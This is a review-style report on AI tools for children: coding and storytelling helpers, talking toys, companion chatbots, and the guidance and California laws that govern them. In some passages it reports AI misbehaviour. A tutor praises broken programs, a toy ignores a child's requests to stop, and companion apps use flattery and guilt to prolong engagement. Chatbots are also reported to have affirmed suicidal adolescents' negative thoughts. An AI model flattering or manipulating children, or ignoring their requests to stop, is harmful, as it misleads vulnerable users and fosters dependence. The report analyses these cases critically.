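The test covered vocabulary but not storytelling, on which the recordings are less favourable to the AI. A child's typical answer to Mathemyths contained about 0.7 ideas or details, compared with 1.0 for an answer to the researcher, though this difference may be due to chance. On a similar count, Mathemyths contributed about 2.6 ideas or details and the researcher 1.9. So the AI seems to have supplied more than three times as much of the story as the child did, while the researcher supplied about twice as much.

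Children were also unsure how to answer in 10% of their replies to Mathemyths, compared with 2% of their replies to the researcher. Some of the Mathemyths questions were strange. One was how the characters could use a cloud to speed up their journey, whereas a researcher asked how they could get through a traffic circle faster. A six-year-old may enjoy the cloud question more, but the traffic circle question is easier to answer.

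*Tinker Tales* (2026) lets the child make more of the decisions. The child picks the characters and then, at each stage of the story, a place, an object and an emotion. The AI turns these choices into a passage and asks questions to help the child develop it. The child controls the plot, but choosing a forest is a different skill from describing one. That difference may not matter if the aim is to get a shy four-year-old talking, but it matters more for a ten-year-old who is learning to write.

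### Papert and learning by making

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and educator, thought that people learn best by making things, a theory known as constructionism. His best-known example is the Logo turtle, a small robot or a shape on a screen that children move by writing commands. Scratch, which Mitchel Resnick's group at MIT developed, similarly lets children make games, stories and animations by snapping together coloured blocks of code.

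A child who wants the Scratch cat to walk in a square can put a "move" block and a "turn" block inside a loop that repeats four times. The turn block is set to 15 degrees by default, so the cat walks in a slight curve until the child works out that each corner needs 90 degrees. The child can see the mistake without waiting for a teacher to mark it, and cares about fixing it because the cat is part of the child's own game.

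AI can remove this step by supplying a script that already contains the value 90. Newman, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *I want it to talk like Darth Vader* that a child using Scratch has to choose every part of a creation, while generative AI takes on the role of creator. Children can generate many pictures without learning anatomy, colour theory or perspective.

### Coding helpers that children can overrule

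One response is to let AI start the work and leave the child to finish it. *ChatScratch* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) adds three kinds of optional help to Scratch. A child who is short of ideas can ask for pictures as inspiration. An image generator can polish the child's own sketch while keeping its outline. A child who doesn't know how to make a character jump, for example, can ask aloud, and the helper names the kinds of block to look for. If that isn't enough, the child can press a button to add a short working script to the project.

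The 24 children in the study were beginners aged 6 to 12. Each made one project with ChatScratch and one with ordinary Scratch, in sessions two days apart. On average, they kept 74% of the code that ChatScratch suggested, and 54% of the code in their finished projects was their own. For example, a child might get 20 blocks from ChatScratch, keep 15 and add 18 of their own.

These percentages are hard to interpret. A child may keep a block because it does what they want or because they never looked at it. Changing 15 degrees to 90 may take more thought than adding ten blocks, but counting blocks is a poor way to detect that.

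Projects made with ChatScratch also scored higher for code quality, at 13.2 out of 21 compared with 8.1 without it. But the software scored the whole project, including the parts the AI had written. Three Scratch teachers rated the originality of the artwork at 4.3 out of 5 with ChatScratch and 2.2 without it, based on how far it was the child's own creation rather than taken from an existing source. Using the ready-made cat would therefore lose a child points, but a sketch redrawn by the AI could still score well.

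One boy using ordinary Scratch kept the ready-made cat and programmed it to grow, change colour and clone itself. Chen and colleagues give this project as an example of an incomplete story, but it may have been one of the better projects for practising programming.

The children used the drawing tool with some care. A ten-year-old who wanted a kung fu tiger sketched its shape, added colour on the second try and adjusted its pose on the third. On average, children had the tool polish their sketches seven times in half an hour. Although the AI did much of the drawing, the children were choosing and revising, which are part of making a picture.

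Another helper gives children less ready-made code. *Scratch Copilot* (Druga and Ko, 2025) describes a chatbot that sits beside the coding area of a Scratch-like program. It was instructed to keep replies to a short phrase, start with a question, and give the answer only if a child asked the same thing more than twice. It could also generate images. Eighteen children from 11 countries, mostly aged 7 to 12, tried it over video calls with a researcher.

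Thirteen of the 18 children asked the copilot for project ideas, and half turned down at least one of its suggestions. An eight-year-old rejected a timer because it wasn't his idea. A seven-year-old got working code that made a crab bounce, but wanted the crab to flip upside down. A ten-year-old described the copilot as "a teammate who knows coding tricks, but I'm the captain".

Druga and Ko treat these refusals as signs of strong agency. The refusals are encouraging, but they don't show whether the other nine children were less in control, since a child can accept a suggestion because it is good. The researcher was also present throughout, and stepped in two or three times per session when the AI's answers weren't useful. A child alone at home might be quicker to accept whatever works.

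One girl asked an AI for pictures of zombies for her game. She still had to do the coding herself, but in an art lesson the same request would have let her skip the exercise.

Scratch Foundation's July announcement, *Coming Soon* (2025), described an optional assistant that children could set up as a debugging helper, a storytelling partner or a guide to other people's projects, which gives them a say in the kind of help they get. But a child who chooses a storytelling partner still needs it to leave part of the story for them to make up.

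### A tutor that can see the screen

Ten of the children who tried the copilot wished it could see what they were doing. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) tested a tutor with that ability in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*. In December 2025, 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 worked on set Scratch tasks, beginning with the cat and the square, while talking to a version of Google's Gemini that could see their screens. The tutor had instructions to help without giving away the solution.

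No single reply gave a full solution, but when there was an error to discuss, the tutor missed it in 61.5% of its replies, compared with 15.7% in a trial run with an adult in a quiet room. One child complained to someone nearby that when the program went wrong, the tutor said it was great. Before they started, the children had watched a video warning that the tutor could be wrong, yet nine of the 23 said afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct.

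Newer models would probably catch more of the mistakes, but the pattern of conversation may be harder to change. About 91% of what the children said to the tutor about their work was a response to something it had said, and their typical turn was six words long, compared with 34 for the tutor. None of them asked about a general programming idea, such as what a loop is for. "Could you please be quiet? Thank you" was one of 54 requests from children for a pause or for time to work alone.

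So a tutor can ask many questions and never give away the answer, yet still lead the whole session. The copilot's users seem to have led more, perhaps because they were making their own games and had ideas of their own to defend. Children with a set task have less reason to say that a suggestion isn't their idea. A helper that talks during creative work should probably give children an obvious way to make it wait.

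### Confidence and authorship

Children also need to believe that they can make things. This belief, which psychologists call creative self-efficacy, tends to fall as children move up through school. Newman and colleagues explored how AI might affect it in six 90-minute workshops between February and May 2023. The 12 participants, aged 7 to 13, belonged to a design group at the University of Washington and used ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E 2 and several music tools.

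The results often disappointed the children. Damian, 11, asked ChatGPT for a sad poem about a rock, then a sadder one, then one that would make other rocks cry. It kept producing much the same poem, and he left upset. Children responded to disappointing results by rewording the request, adding information, or giving up and trying another idea. They persisted longer when they cared about the subject.

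Knowing a subject well also made the children more willing to do without the AI. Zane, 7, and Diago, 10, decided that ChatGPT didn't understand their version of *Back to the Future*, so they wrote the story themselves and used DALL·E only for the pictures. Their story was much shorter than the 12 pages that two other children produced with both tools, but they did more of the writing themselves.

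Newman and colleagues think AI can build confidence if adults help children understand what a tool can do and adapt their requests. This is plausible because success is one of the main sources of confidence, and AI lets a child who draws badly see an idea on the page within seconds. But the success may only make the child confident about using the tool. The researchers judged confidence from what the children said and did, rather than measuring it before and after the workshops. Between five and eight adults took part in each session, which is far more support than most children get. Today's models would also write Damian a better poem, which would spare him the frustration but give him less reason to write it himself.

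The children had firm but varied views about authorship. Most would be sad or disappointed to get a birthday card that a friend had written with ChatGPT, because it would take less effort and mean less. Diago thought it would be fine if the friend started with the AI's text and added to it. Damian felt that a book written entirely by AI would spoil some of the joy of reading. Diago was less sure he would mind, since such a book might contain more information. Much like adults, the children cared about how much of the work a person had done and what the work was for.

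### AI in pretend play

Pretend play, such as turning a cardboard box into a clinic, leaves no product. Inventing is the whole activity, so an AI that invents too much takes the play away from the children. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents about an imagined AI play partner. No children took part, and nine of the parents had graduate degrees, so their views may not be typical.

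The parents wanted the child to lead. One said boredom is important because it gives children time to create new worlds. Several thought AI might help children who find pretend play difficult, for example by letting an autistic child rehearse a conversation before meeting other children. But half were against the idea overall. They feared children would lose imagination or have less contact with people, and some worried that children would become attached to the AI.

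Some parents also admitted that they found pretend play exhausting. They liked the idea of an AI that would give them a character or the start of a story, to make playing with their children easier. This may be the safest of the roles they imagined, because the child still has a human partner and the AI does some of the inventing for the adult rather than for the child.

Research has not fully settled how much a child would lose if AI took over pretend play. Children who play in more complex ways tend to have better social skills, but Oh and colleagues cite a review that doubted whether pretend play itself causes broad benefits. They recommend that an AI offer short prompts and not fill every pause with ideas. Designers could follow this advice before the research is settled, because a child who has stopped talking may be thinking.

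### Whose idea was it, and what can the child do next?

Researchers have tried to measure a child's share of a joint work by counting ideas, tracing blocks of code, asking experts to rate originality and recording which suggestions the child refused. Each method can miss the contribution that matters most. If the AI writes 19 sentences about a dragon and the child adds one saying that it is afraid of soup, the child has written 5% of the story but may have contributed its only memorable idea. A child who rejects ten of the AI's names for the dragon and accepts the eleventh has made many decisions but hasn't invented a name.

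It would help to see what the child can do with the work without the AI. A child whose program makes a cat walk in a square could try to make it walk in a triangle, which takes three turns of 120 degrees. Many would try 60 first, see that it fails and have to think about why. For a story, the child could change the ending and explain what else would have to change. This would show whether the child understands the work well enough to take it further, though not who had the original idea.

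There is hardly any evidence on whether children create better on their own after working with AI. Mathemyths tested children on mathematical words but not on whether they later told richer stories. ChatScratch unintentionally came closer, because it varied the order of the sessions and some children used ordinary Scratch two days after using the AI. The order made no significant difference overall, but with 24 children the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. *MindScratch* (2024), in which 24 fifth-graders used both an AI helper and ordinary Scratch, was also designed to compare what children made with and without the tool, not whether using it improved their later work.

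A better trial would last for months. It could randomly assign children to make stories or games with an AI partner, with an adult or by themselves, and then have all of them make something new without help. Judges who did not know each child's group would rate the results. They should also look at how much the works differ from each other, because a model might give every child good but similar ideas. In the ChatScratch study, three children chose the tortoise and the hare for their animal story. One moved the race to a city, and another replaced the animals with a Tibetan fox and a pika, which he had seen in a wildlife documentary.

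## Talking toys and companion chatbots: emotional dependence

Some children use AI for company rather than to get something done, and the main worry is that they will become emotionally dependent on it. Young children talk to soft toys with a chatbot inside, such as Curio's Gabbo, Grem and Grok. Teenagers talk to companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika, which play a friend or a fictional character, or use ChatGPT in the same way.

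### Company is not like homework

Dependence on a toy for comfort is harder to test than dependence on a chatbot for schoolwork, where a teacher can ask a pupil to work out 457 ÷ 9 without help. Missing a broken talking toy badly may not be a sign of harm, since children also miss a lost teddy bear and few parents would call that harmful. It matters more whether the child still looks for friends, tells a parent when something is wrong and can calm down alone. These behaviours change slowly, so researchers would have to follow children for months.

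Fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, is also harder to apply to companions than to tutors. A good mathematics tutor teaches children to work without it, but people don't normally plan to outgrow a friend, and a company that sells a companion by subscription loses money if the child outgrows it.

Attachment to toys is normal. Gökçe Şahin of the Technical University of Munich points out that young children readily treat objects as alive, a tendency psychologists call animism. Many also have imaginary friends. But with an ordinary teddy bear, the child makes up both sides of the conversation and decides when it ends, whereas an AI toy produces its own side.

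Four design features probably make attachment stronger:

- **Claims to feelings.** Michael Robb of Common Sense Media warns that AI companions claim real feelings and consciousness that they do not have.
- **Memory of the child.** A toy that brings up yesterday's quarrel seems to know the child. Oh and colleagues describe a study of toys that simulated emotions and remembered information. Children saw them as social beings even when the toys responded in unexpected ways.
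- **Flattery.** A companion that agrees with everything is easier company than a classmate.
- **Prompts to keep talking.** Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite research on companion apps that use tactics ranging from arousing curiosity to making the user feel guilty.

Most products combine these features, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

### How many children confide in AI

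In its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media found that 49% of American AI users aged 9 to 17 had asked AI for advice on decisions about their future or goals. Forty per cent had practised conversations or social skills with it, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. The share who had discussed feelings or personal problems was 29% among 9- to 12-year-olds and 48% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Most of those who had these discussions did so only occasionally, and 13% of all AI users did so at least once a week.

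Few children preferred AI to people. When asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

Lonely children were more likely than those who were hardly ever lonely to have discussed their feelings with AI (45% compared with 31%). Common Sense Media warns that one survey can't show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI.

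Estimates of AI companion use vary widely. Nearly three in four American teenagers have used AI companions, according to *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a Common Sense Media press release on a 2025 survey. In Britain, Hallitschke and colleagues report, Ofcom found that 11% of AI users aged 8 to 17 had used AI as a companion. The British children were younger on average, and the American survey defined companions broadly. According to Kim and colleagues, its definition included ordinary chatbots when teenagers talked to them about their day.

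### Small children with a talking toy

In a 2026 study, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a talking AI toy, at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent. The study, described in the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, was part of a project on children up to the age of five. Children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. When a five-year-old told Gabbo that they loved it, the toy responded with a "friendly reminder" to stick to its guidelines. A three-year-old said "I'm sad", but Gabbo misheard and replied that it was a happy little bot and wanted to keep the fun going. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, Gabbo said it could not open the present and changed the subject.

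Goodacre says the hugs and kisses might simply reflect the children's vivid imaginations. The study had no comparison group and did not follow the children afterwards, so it can't show whether any of them became dependent. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found only seven studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under, and little or no evidence on how the toys affect development or mental health.

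Gabbo's failures may even limit attachment, since children are less likely to enjoy the company of a toy that responds to affection with a reminder about guidelines. A toy that heard correctly and responded kindly would comfort children better, but it would also be easier to depend on.

Older children had a different problem, which was getting the toys to stop. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave Curio's three toys to eight American children aged 6 to 11 in two design sessions. The toys were supposed to switch off at the words "go to sleep". One boy, Elias, tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds", but his toy kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it hadn't listened to him "like 26 million times". The cause may have been clumsy software rather than a deliberate attempt to keep him playing, but either way he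 needed an adult's help to stop it.

The toys also stayed friendly whatever the children said. When Elias and another boy mocked a toy by asking whether it had chocolate on its face, it replied that they were its favourite candy. Dangol and colleagues worry that a toy that never objects teaches children nothing about the limits of teasing, and ask whether toys could signal discomfort. But a toy that acts hurt implies that it has feelings, so it could end the game instead.

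### What children want their own toys to become

Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, let 76 children aged 7 to 9 decide how an AI toy should behave. The children attended summer programmes in five American elementary schools. During a two-week workshop led by teachers, each child chose a familiar toy, most often a stuffed animal, and described its job, its personality and what it must not do. The children entered these choices on a website called ToyTalk, which turned them into instructions for a chatbot. They then typed or spoke to the chatbot, with a photo of the toy on the screen, and could change the settings whenever they liked.

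The researchers analysed 71 of the designs. In 29, the toy's job was to help or look after people, for example by cleaning or helping with homework. In another 16, it was to keep people company or comfort them. Two-thirds of the children wanted the toy to have a warm personality, for example to be kind or friendly, and few mentioned intelligence. The most common rule, in 41 designs, was that the toy must not be rude or mean.

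The children then tested what they had made. Most of their test questions were about who the toy was, what it knew and what it could do. Of the 68 children whose conversations the researchers analysed, 36 also tested the toy's memory and 24 tested their relationship with it, with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?" One child told a toy that its name was Mia and came back the next day to check that it remembered.

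Xiao and colleagues found 58 occasions when a toy did not behave as a child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot or contradicted something about itself or the child, and the child nearly always corrected or reminded it. Children changed the toy's settings on only three of the 58 occasions. They may have been treating the toy as a forgetful friend, or just found it quicker to type "Your name is Will" than to change the settings.

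So children of this age tend to want a toy that is warm and remembers things, and both features are likely to encourage attachment. The study does not show that the children became attached. Only 4% of their tests were relationship questions, and any curious child might ask a new character "Do you like me?" The children also used a website in class, not a soft toy in bed at night, and part of their task was to test the toy.

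Designing a toy could weaken or strengthen a child's attachment to it. A child who has typed "kind" into a settings box has reason to suspect that the toy is kind because of that setting. Xiao and colleagues suggest building lessons on this. For example, a child who imagines that a toy knows when they are sad could be asked how it would know. But Xiao and colleagues also cite research showing that young children value things they have made more than equivalent things made by others.

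### Adolescents compare two chatbots

Kim and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's way of speaking affects adolescents' feelings about it. They recruited online 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose project group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend, saying "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". In the other, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings and described what many students go through. In both, it encouraged the student to talk to the group.

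| Adolescents' average rating, out of 5 | Friend-like chatbot | Chatbot that said it had no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the other one and 19% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53% still preferred the friend-like chatbot, while 29% preferred the other.

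Adolescents put less trust in the chatbot that was open about having no feelings, and this openness may also have made it seem less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant.

The adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the other one, and reported more stress and anxiety. They also got on less well with other children than those who liked both chatbots. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. On the anxiety scale, where 50 is the average for their age and the standard deviation is 10, those who preferred the friend-like chatbot scored 51 and those who preferred the other one 45.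 The first group was therefore about average and the second less anxious than average, but the second group had only about 35 adolescents.

These findings don't show that the friend-like style caused distress. Each adolescent read both conversations in a survey that took about 15 minutes, and the researchers measured distress only once. Anxious adolescents may find warm words more appealing. Companion apps may have affected the 58% who had already used them. Something else, such as parents' behaviour, may have influenced both adolescents' anxiety and their taste in chatbots. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which anxiety and depression at 13 predicted later use of technology for company or escape, which suggests that distress often comes first.

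The experiment shows that wording alone can make a chatbot seem closer and more human. It can't show which words had this effect, because the chatbots differed in several ways at once. The friend-like one also said it was "proud" of the student and promised support "no matter what happens". It would be useful to know how adolescents respond to a chatbot that is warm but says it has no feelings.

### The empathy gap

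Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher, argues that conversational AI has an "empathy gap". As Hallitschke and colleagues describe the argument, these systems favour affirming conversation over a genuine assessment of risk. A chatbot can sound like a caring adult without understanding what the child feels or knowing whether the child is safe. Children are especially vulnerable because they find it hard to judge how alive an AI is.

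Gabbo replied cheerfully to the sad three-year-old because it had misheard, which better speech recognition could prevent. But even if the toy had heard correctly and said how sorry it was, it could not have responded as a parent can. The child might have lost a biscuit or might be afraid of someone at home, and a parent can look at the child's face, remember what happened that morning and do something about it. More fluent sympathy from the toy makes this difference harder to notice, because it gives the child less reason to go and find the parent.

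Kurian's argument applies less well to a 15-year-old who describes a problem in detail. A chatbot can often recognise from the text that the problem is serious and suggest where to get help, but it can't check whether the teenager goes.

### Could a companion help a lonely child?

The best argument for companions is that children can use them to practise social skills. Şahin suggests that shy children, or those whose development limits their contact with others, could become more confident with their peers by practising with AI. Parents interviewed in research that Kim and colleagues cite also liked the idea of practice without embarrassment. A boy who rehearses asking to join a football game, and then asks, has used the AI as scaffolding. But he also needs to practise being told "no", and a companion built to please is unlikely to refuse him.

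AI can also offer comfort when no one else is available. Kim and colleagues cite research in which adults said that conversations with friend-like chatbots made them less lonely because they felt heard. That could matter a great deal to an isolated child. But those adults mostly learned to make friends before they had chatbots, and feeling less lonely after a conversation doesn't make it easier to find a friend.

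The argument against companions is that they could replace people or respond dangerously in a crisis. Kim and colleagues mention highly publicised cases of adolescents who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. The chatbots used intimate, affirming language and sometimes agreed with the adolescents' negative thoughts. These cases don't establish how common serious harm is, or what would have happened without the chatbot, but they justify safeguards. There is also some evidence of less extreme harm. Oh and colleagues report that playful use of companion chatbots can develop into strong attachment and overuse in some teenagers, though they caution against applying this to younger children.

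Neither the case for AI companions nor the case against them rests on good long-term evidence, and isolated children may have both the most to gain and the most to lose. Using a chatbot to rehearse conversations with people is easier to defend than using it as a companion, because rehearsal has a purpose outside the chat and a natural end. A toy that acts as a friend is harder to justify for a three-year-old, who above all needs practice with people.

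### Remedies and whether anyone has tested them

| Remedy | What a toy or chatbot might do | Tested with children? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements that it is not alive | Tell the child "I'm a toy, so I don't have feelings" | Partly, using written conversations and robots, but only for effects on how children see the AI |
| Limits on memory | Remember its own name and stories but delete what the child confides | Apparently not |
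| Natural endings | Stop when the child says "go to bed", and not suggest another game | Apparently not with AI toys |
| Handing over to an adult | Suggest telling a parent, and help the child find the words | Apparently not; surveys show only that some chatbots suggest sources of help |

Plain statements that a toy or chatbot is not human have the most evidence behind them. Kim and colleagues ran their own experiment and also cite research in which younger children saw a robot as less human and less trustworthy when it was open about lacking human feelings. But no one has shown that such statements prevent dependence. A child can know that a toy is not alive and still need it, and adolescents under more stress tended to prefer the chatbot that made no such statement. Şahin also cites a 2026 article in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders that chatbots are not human can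 be risky. A lonely child might feel worse on hearing that the only one listening is a machine. Timing and tone probably matter. After "I love you", a toy could thank the child, explain that toys can't love and ask who the child likes to hug.

Limits on memory conflict with what children want, since many of those using ToyTalk checked whether their toys remembered. Designers could separate the toy's memory of its own character from its memory of the child. A bear could then remember that its name is Mia without remembering that the child cried. Companies should also avoid charging for memory, because a child who is attached to a toy is in a poor position to bargain. In the sessions with Curio's toys, a girl called Sofia completed a comic in which a toy forgot her school friends and asked for $4.99 to extend its memory, and she tried to negotiate the price.

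Natural endings have the fewest drawbacks. A toy could finish the story, say goodnight and stay silent until the child starts again, like a video player with autoplay turned off. Companies could test this quickly by counting how often children stop a toy on the first try.

Chatbots most need to involve an adult when a child is in trouble, and some state initiatives in the US already call for them to detect distress and pass on serious cases. In Common Sense Media's survey, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, and 48% of the lonely children in that group, said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. No one knows how many followed the advice. Children may not tell an adult unprompted. Only a third of those who had been shown something by a chatbot that they felt was wrong for their age told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

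A toy could alert a parent directly, but children may see that as a betrayal. In another of the comics, a toy revealed a child's secret to the family. Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the trash, and a girl called Ivy decided never to tell it a secret again. The child may also be afraid of the parent. A toy should make clear from the start that it can't keep secrets about danger, and a chatbot for teenagers should offer a choice of adults to turn to, both inside and outside the home.

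## Guidance and laws on AI for children

Companies decide whether their AI toys fall silent at bedtime or their AI tutors hold back answers, unless a law or a customer demands it. UNICEF, the charity 5Rights and researchers at Oxford have published guidance that covers both skills and emotional dependence, though often vaguely. California's chatbot laws are much more precise. They cover danger, emotional dependence and the use of children's personal data, but impose no duties related to learning.

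### What the guidance asks of designers

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (third edition, 2025) sets ten requirements for governments and companies, including supporting children's development and well-being and preparing children for developments in AI. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* (2026), a shorter statement for organisations that build, buy or govern AI, calls more directly for AI that helps children "learn how to think, not just what to think" and encourages healthy independence instead of emotional dependency.

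Before launch, a product team would have to answer four questions: whether a child could encounter the system, what happens if one does, what data the system collects, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. UNICEF also suggests inviting a child development expert to a product review. An outsider could check that the team did these things and that someone had the authority to stop the launch. Checking whether children had learned how to think would be much harder, and none of the four questions is about what a child can do afterwards without the AI.

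5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) is voluntary too, but it sets out a procedure from the first idea for a product to its retirement. Teams must consider what happens when a child does "something predictable but unwanted"; the code gives the example of a child asking a chatbot to do their homework. Teams write down what the product is for, rate the risk of failing each of nine criteria, test the design, fix what fails and prepare a launch report for senior executives to approve. If the product still does not conform, the company must narrow its use or not build it.

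An assessor could use these records to check whether the team had considered homework. But the Code sets no standard for how much a child should still be able to do alone. A team could record the risk, add a study mode that pupils can switch off, and get its signature. 5Rights Foundation's *Press Release on Children & AI Design Code* (2025) called for investment in children's "creativity, critical thinking, and resilience". The Code's list of common risks omits the loss of a skill, though it includes "capture", meaning design that holds a child's attention or draws the child into a relationship with a machine.

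Jun Zhao, who founded Oxford's Child-Centred AI Design Lab, wants designers to start with children's agency. In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Zhao argues that other principles mean little without it, since a child gains nothing from transparency without the skill to interpret what a company discloses. Zhao's most concrete request is that designers make seeking help "visible, voluntary, and configurable" for adolescents who need guidance or are in a conflict with others. For example, a team could put a help button where teenagers can see it, leave them free to ignore it and let them adjust how it works.

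That is the easiest of these duties to check, because a tester can watch whether a 13-year-old finds the button. But it may not achieve much in a mathematics lesson. Khanmigo's help in Tennessee was visible and voluntary, and pupils seldom used it.

### From a principle to a screen

All three sets of guidance include agency, so it is a fair way to judge how much guidance can help a designer. Park and Lee (2026), two researchers at the Korean university KAIST, make a more practical proposal in *Repositioning AI as a Thinking Partner in Child–AI Collaboration*. They interviewed five parents, five primary-school teachers and four child-development researchers, and concluded that children should come up with their own ideas before consulting AI, then use it in stages instead of asking for a finished result. They interviewed no children and did not test the design.

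| Level | What the guidance offers | What the team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | UNICEF: AI should actively support children's agency | What agency means |
| Definition | Zhao: the ability to make meaningful choices, which also takes goals, self-control and reflection | Which choices matter in a division exercise |
| Process | 5Rights Foundation: assess, test, record and approve | What result counts as a pass |
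| Interaction | Park and Lee: the child thinks first, then uses AI in stages | How much thinking is enough, and whether the child can skip it |
| Screen | Nothing | The wording, the buttons and when the answer appears |

Suppose a ten-year-old types 457 ÷ 9. One screen could offer three buttons, for a hint, a worked example or the answer. Another could ask for the child's first step and show no answer until the child has tried. A designer could defend either as support for agency, because the buttons give the child a choice now and the compulsory attempt builds a skill that gives the child more choices later. Park and Lee's proposal favours the second screen, but a designer cannot use the broader principles to choose between the two.

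The experiments are more helpful because they show that many pupils in Turkey asked for the answer when they could get it. Children would probably use only the answer button on the screen with three buttons. A compromise would be to ask the child for a first step, then offer a choice between a hint, a worked example with other numbers, and the full solution followed by 365 ÷ 6 to solve alone. The child could choose how to learn the method but could not skip it.

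An auditor could check a rule this specific by sending a chatbot 200 homework questions from a child's account and counting how many first replies contain the answer. This would measure only what the chatbot does, not whether children learn. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey would probably have passed the check, but it did not raise exam marks.

### Does policy neglect research with children?

Oxford CCAI's *Commentary published at IEEE* argues that policies set broad goals but often lack practical guidance for the people who build AI systems. Researchers in human-computer interaction, which includes child-computer interaction, have worked directly with children for decades, but discussions of AI governance rarely reflect what they learned.

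The first half of this argument is hard to dispute for anyone who has tried to design a screen around "agency", but the second half is somewhat overstated. Zhao contributed to the 5Rights Code. The Digital Futures Commission's guidance for designers, *Age appropriate*, draws explicitly on child-computer interaction. The latest edition of UNICEF's guidance also used a study of children and carers in twelve countries.

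Policymakers who read the research would find few ready-made rules. In the review by Voysey and colleagues, most studies of children's agency with AI did not define "agency". Research with children is more immediately useful for small, practical questions. Two sessions with Curio's toys were enough to show that a child may say "go to bed" to a toy that only responds to "go to sleep". A regulator could require companies to run that kind of test.

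### California's two chatbot laws

California now requires something similar, under the second of two laws. The first, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company advertises it, so it probably includes ChatGPT. It probably also includes a toy like Gabbo, because the law exempts voice-activated speakers only if they do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to stir a user's emotions.

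Child-safety campaigners thought the law was too weak. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that autumn but promised to work on another.

The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The official text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), goes well beyond the first law.

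| Subject | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A reminder to take a break every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| Self-harm | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | The same, plus a direct link to a helpline or a notice to a parent if a threat is credible and imminent |
| Emotional dependence | Tell minors that they are talking to AI | Reasonable measures against claims of feelings, romantic interest, excessive flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
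| Memory of earlier conversations | No rule | Off by default, with some exceptions from age 16 |
| Personal data and advertising | No rule | No sale of children's personal information; limits on targeted advertising |
| Checks | Annual reports on crisis referrals | Risk assessment before release; independent audits later |
| Learning | No rule | No rule |

*Main duties towards children. Most of those in Adam's Law start on 1 July 2027.*

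The rules on emotional dependence are specific enough to change what a designer writes. A chatbot that tells a lonely child it cares and will always be there to listen would probably break at least one of them. Companies must also try to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. But companies only have to take "reasonable measures", so one bad reply would not necessarily break the law.

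Under the California law, a company facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) made this duty sound stricter, reporting that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. The company must not notify a parent under this rule if that could put the child in serious danger, and it must tell the child when it notifies a parent. Once the company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves or died because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

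There also appears to be a period that neither law covers. Adam's Law deletes the older duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but its replacement duties do not start until July 2027. It sets no separate date for the deletion, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January. Unless another law applies, children could have fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

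Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $500 million. Families can also sue over actual harm from violations of the main safeguards, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress.

Companies with products already on the market have until January 2029 for their first independent audit. Those with revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of talking toys, are exempt until 2032. An earlier draft of the law would have been better for research because it included annual audits and a way for qualified researchers to study anonymised audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June. The final law has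 audits every two years and does not provide for that access.

The law gives children one role in the design process, which Druin's scheme would class as tester. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features. Children can show that a feature is hard to find, but the law gives them no say in what the feature should do.

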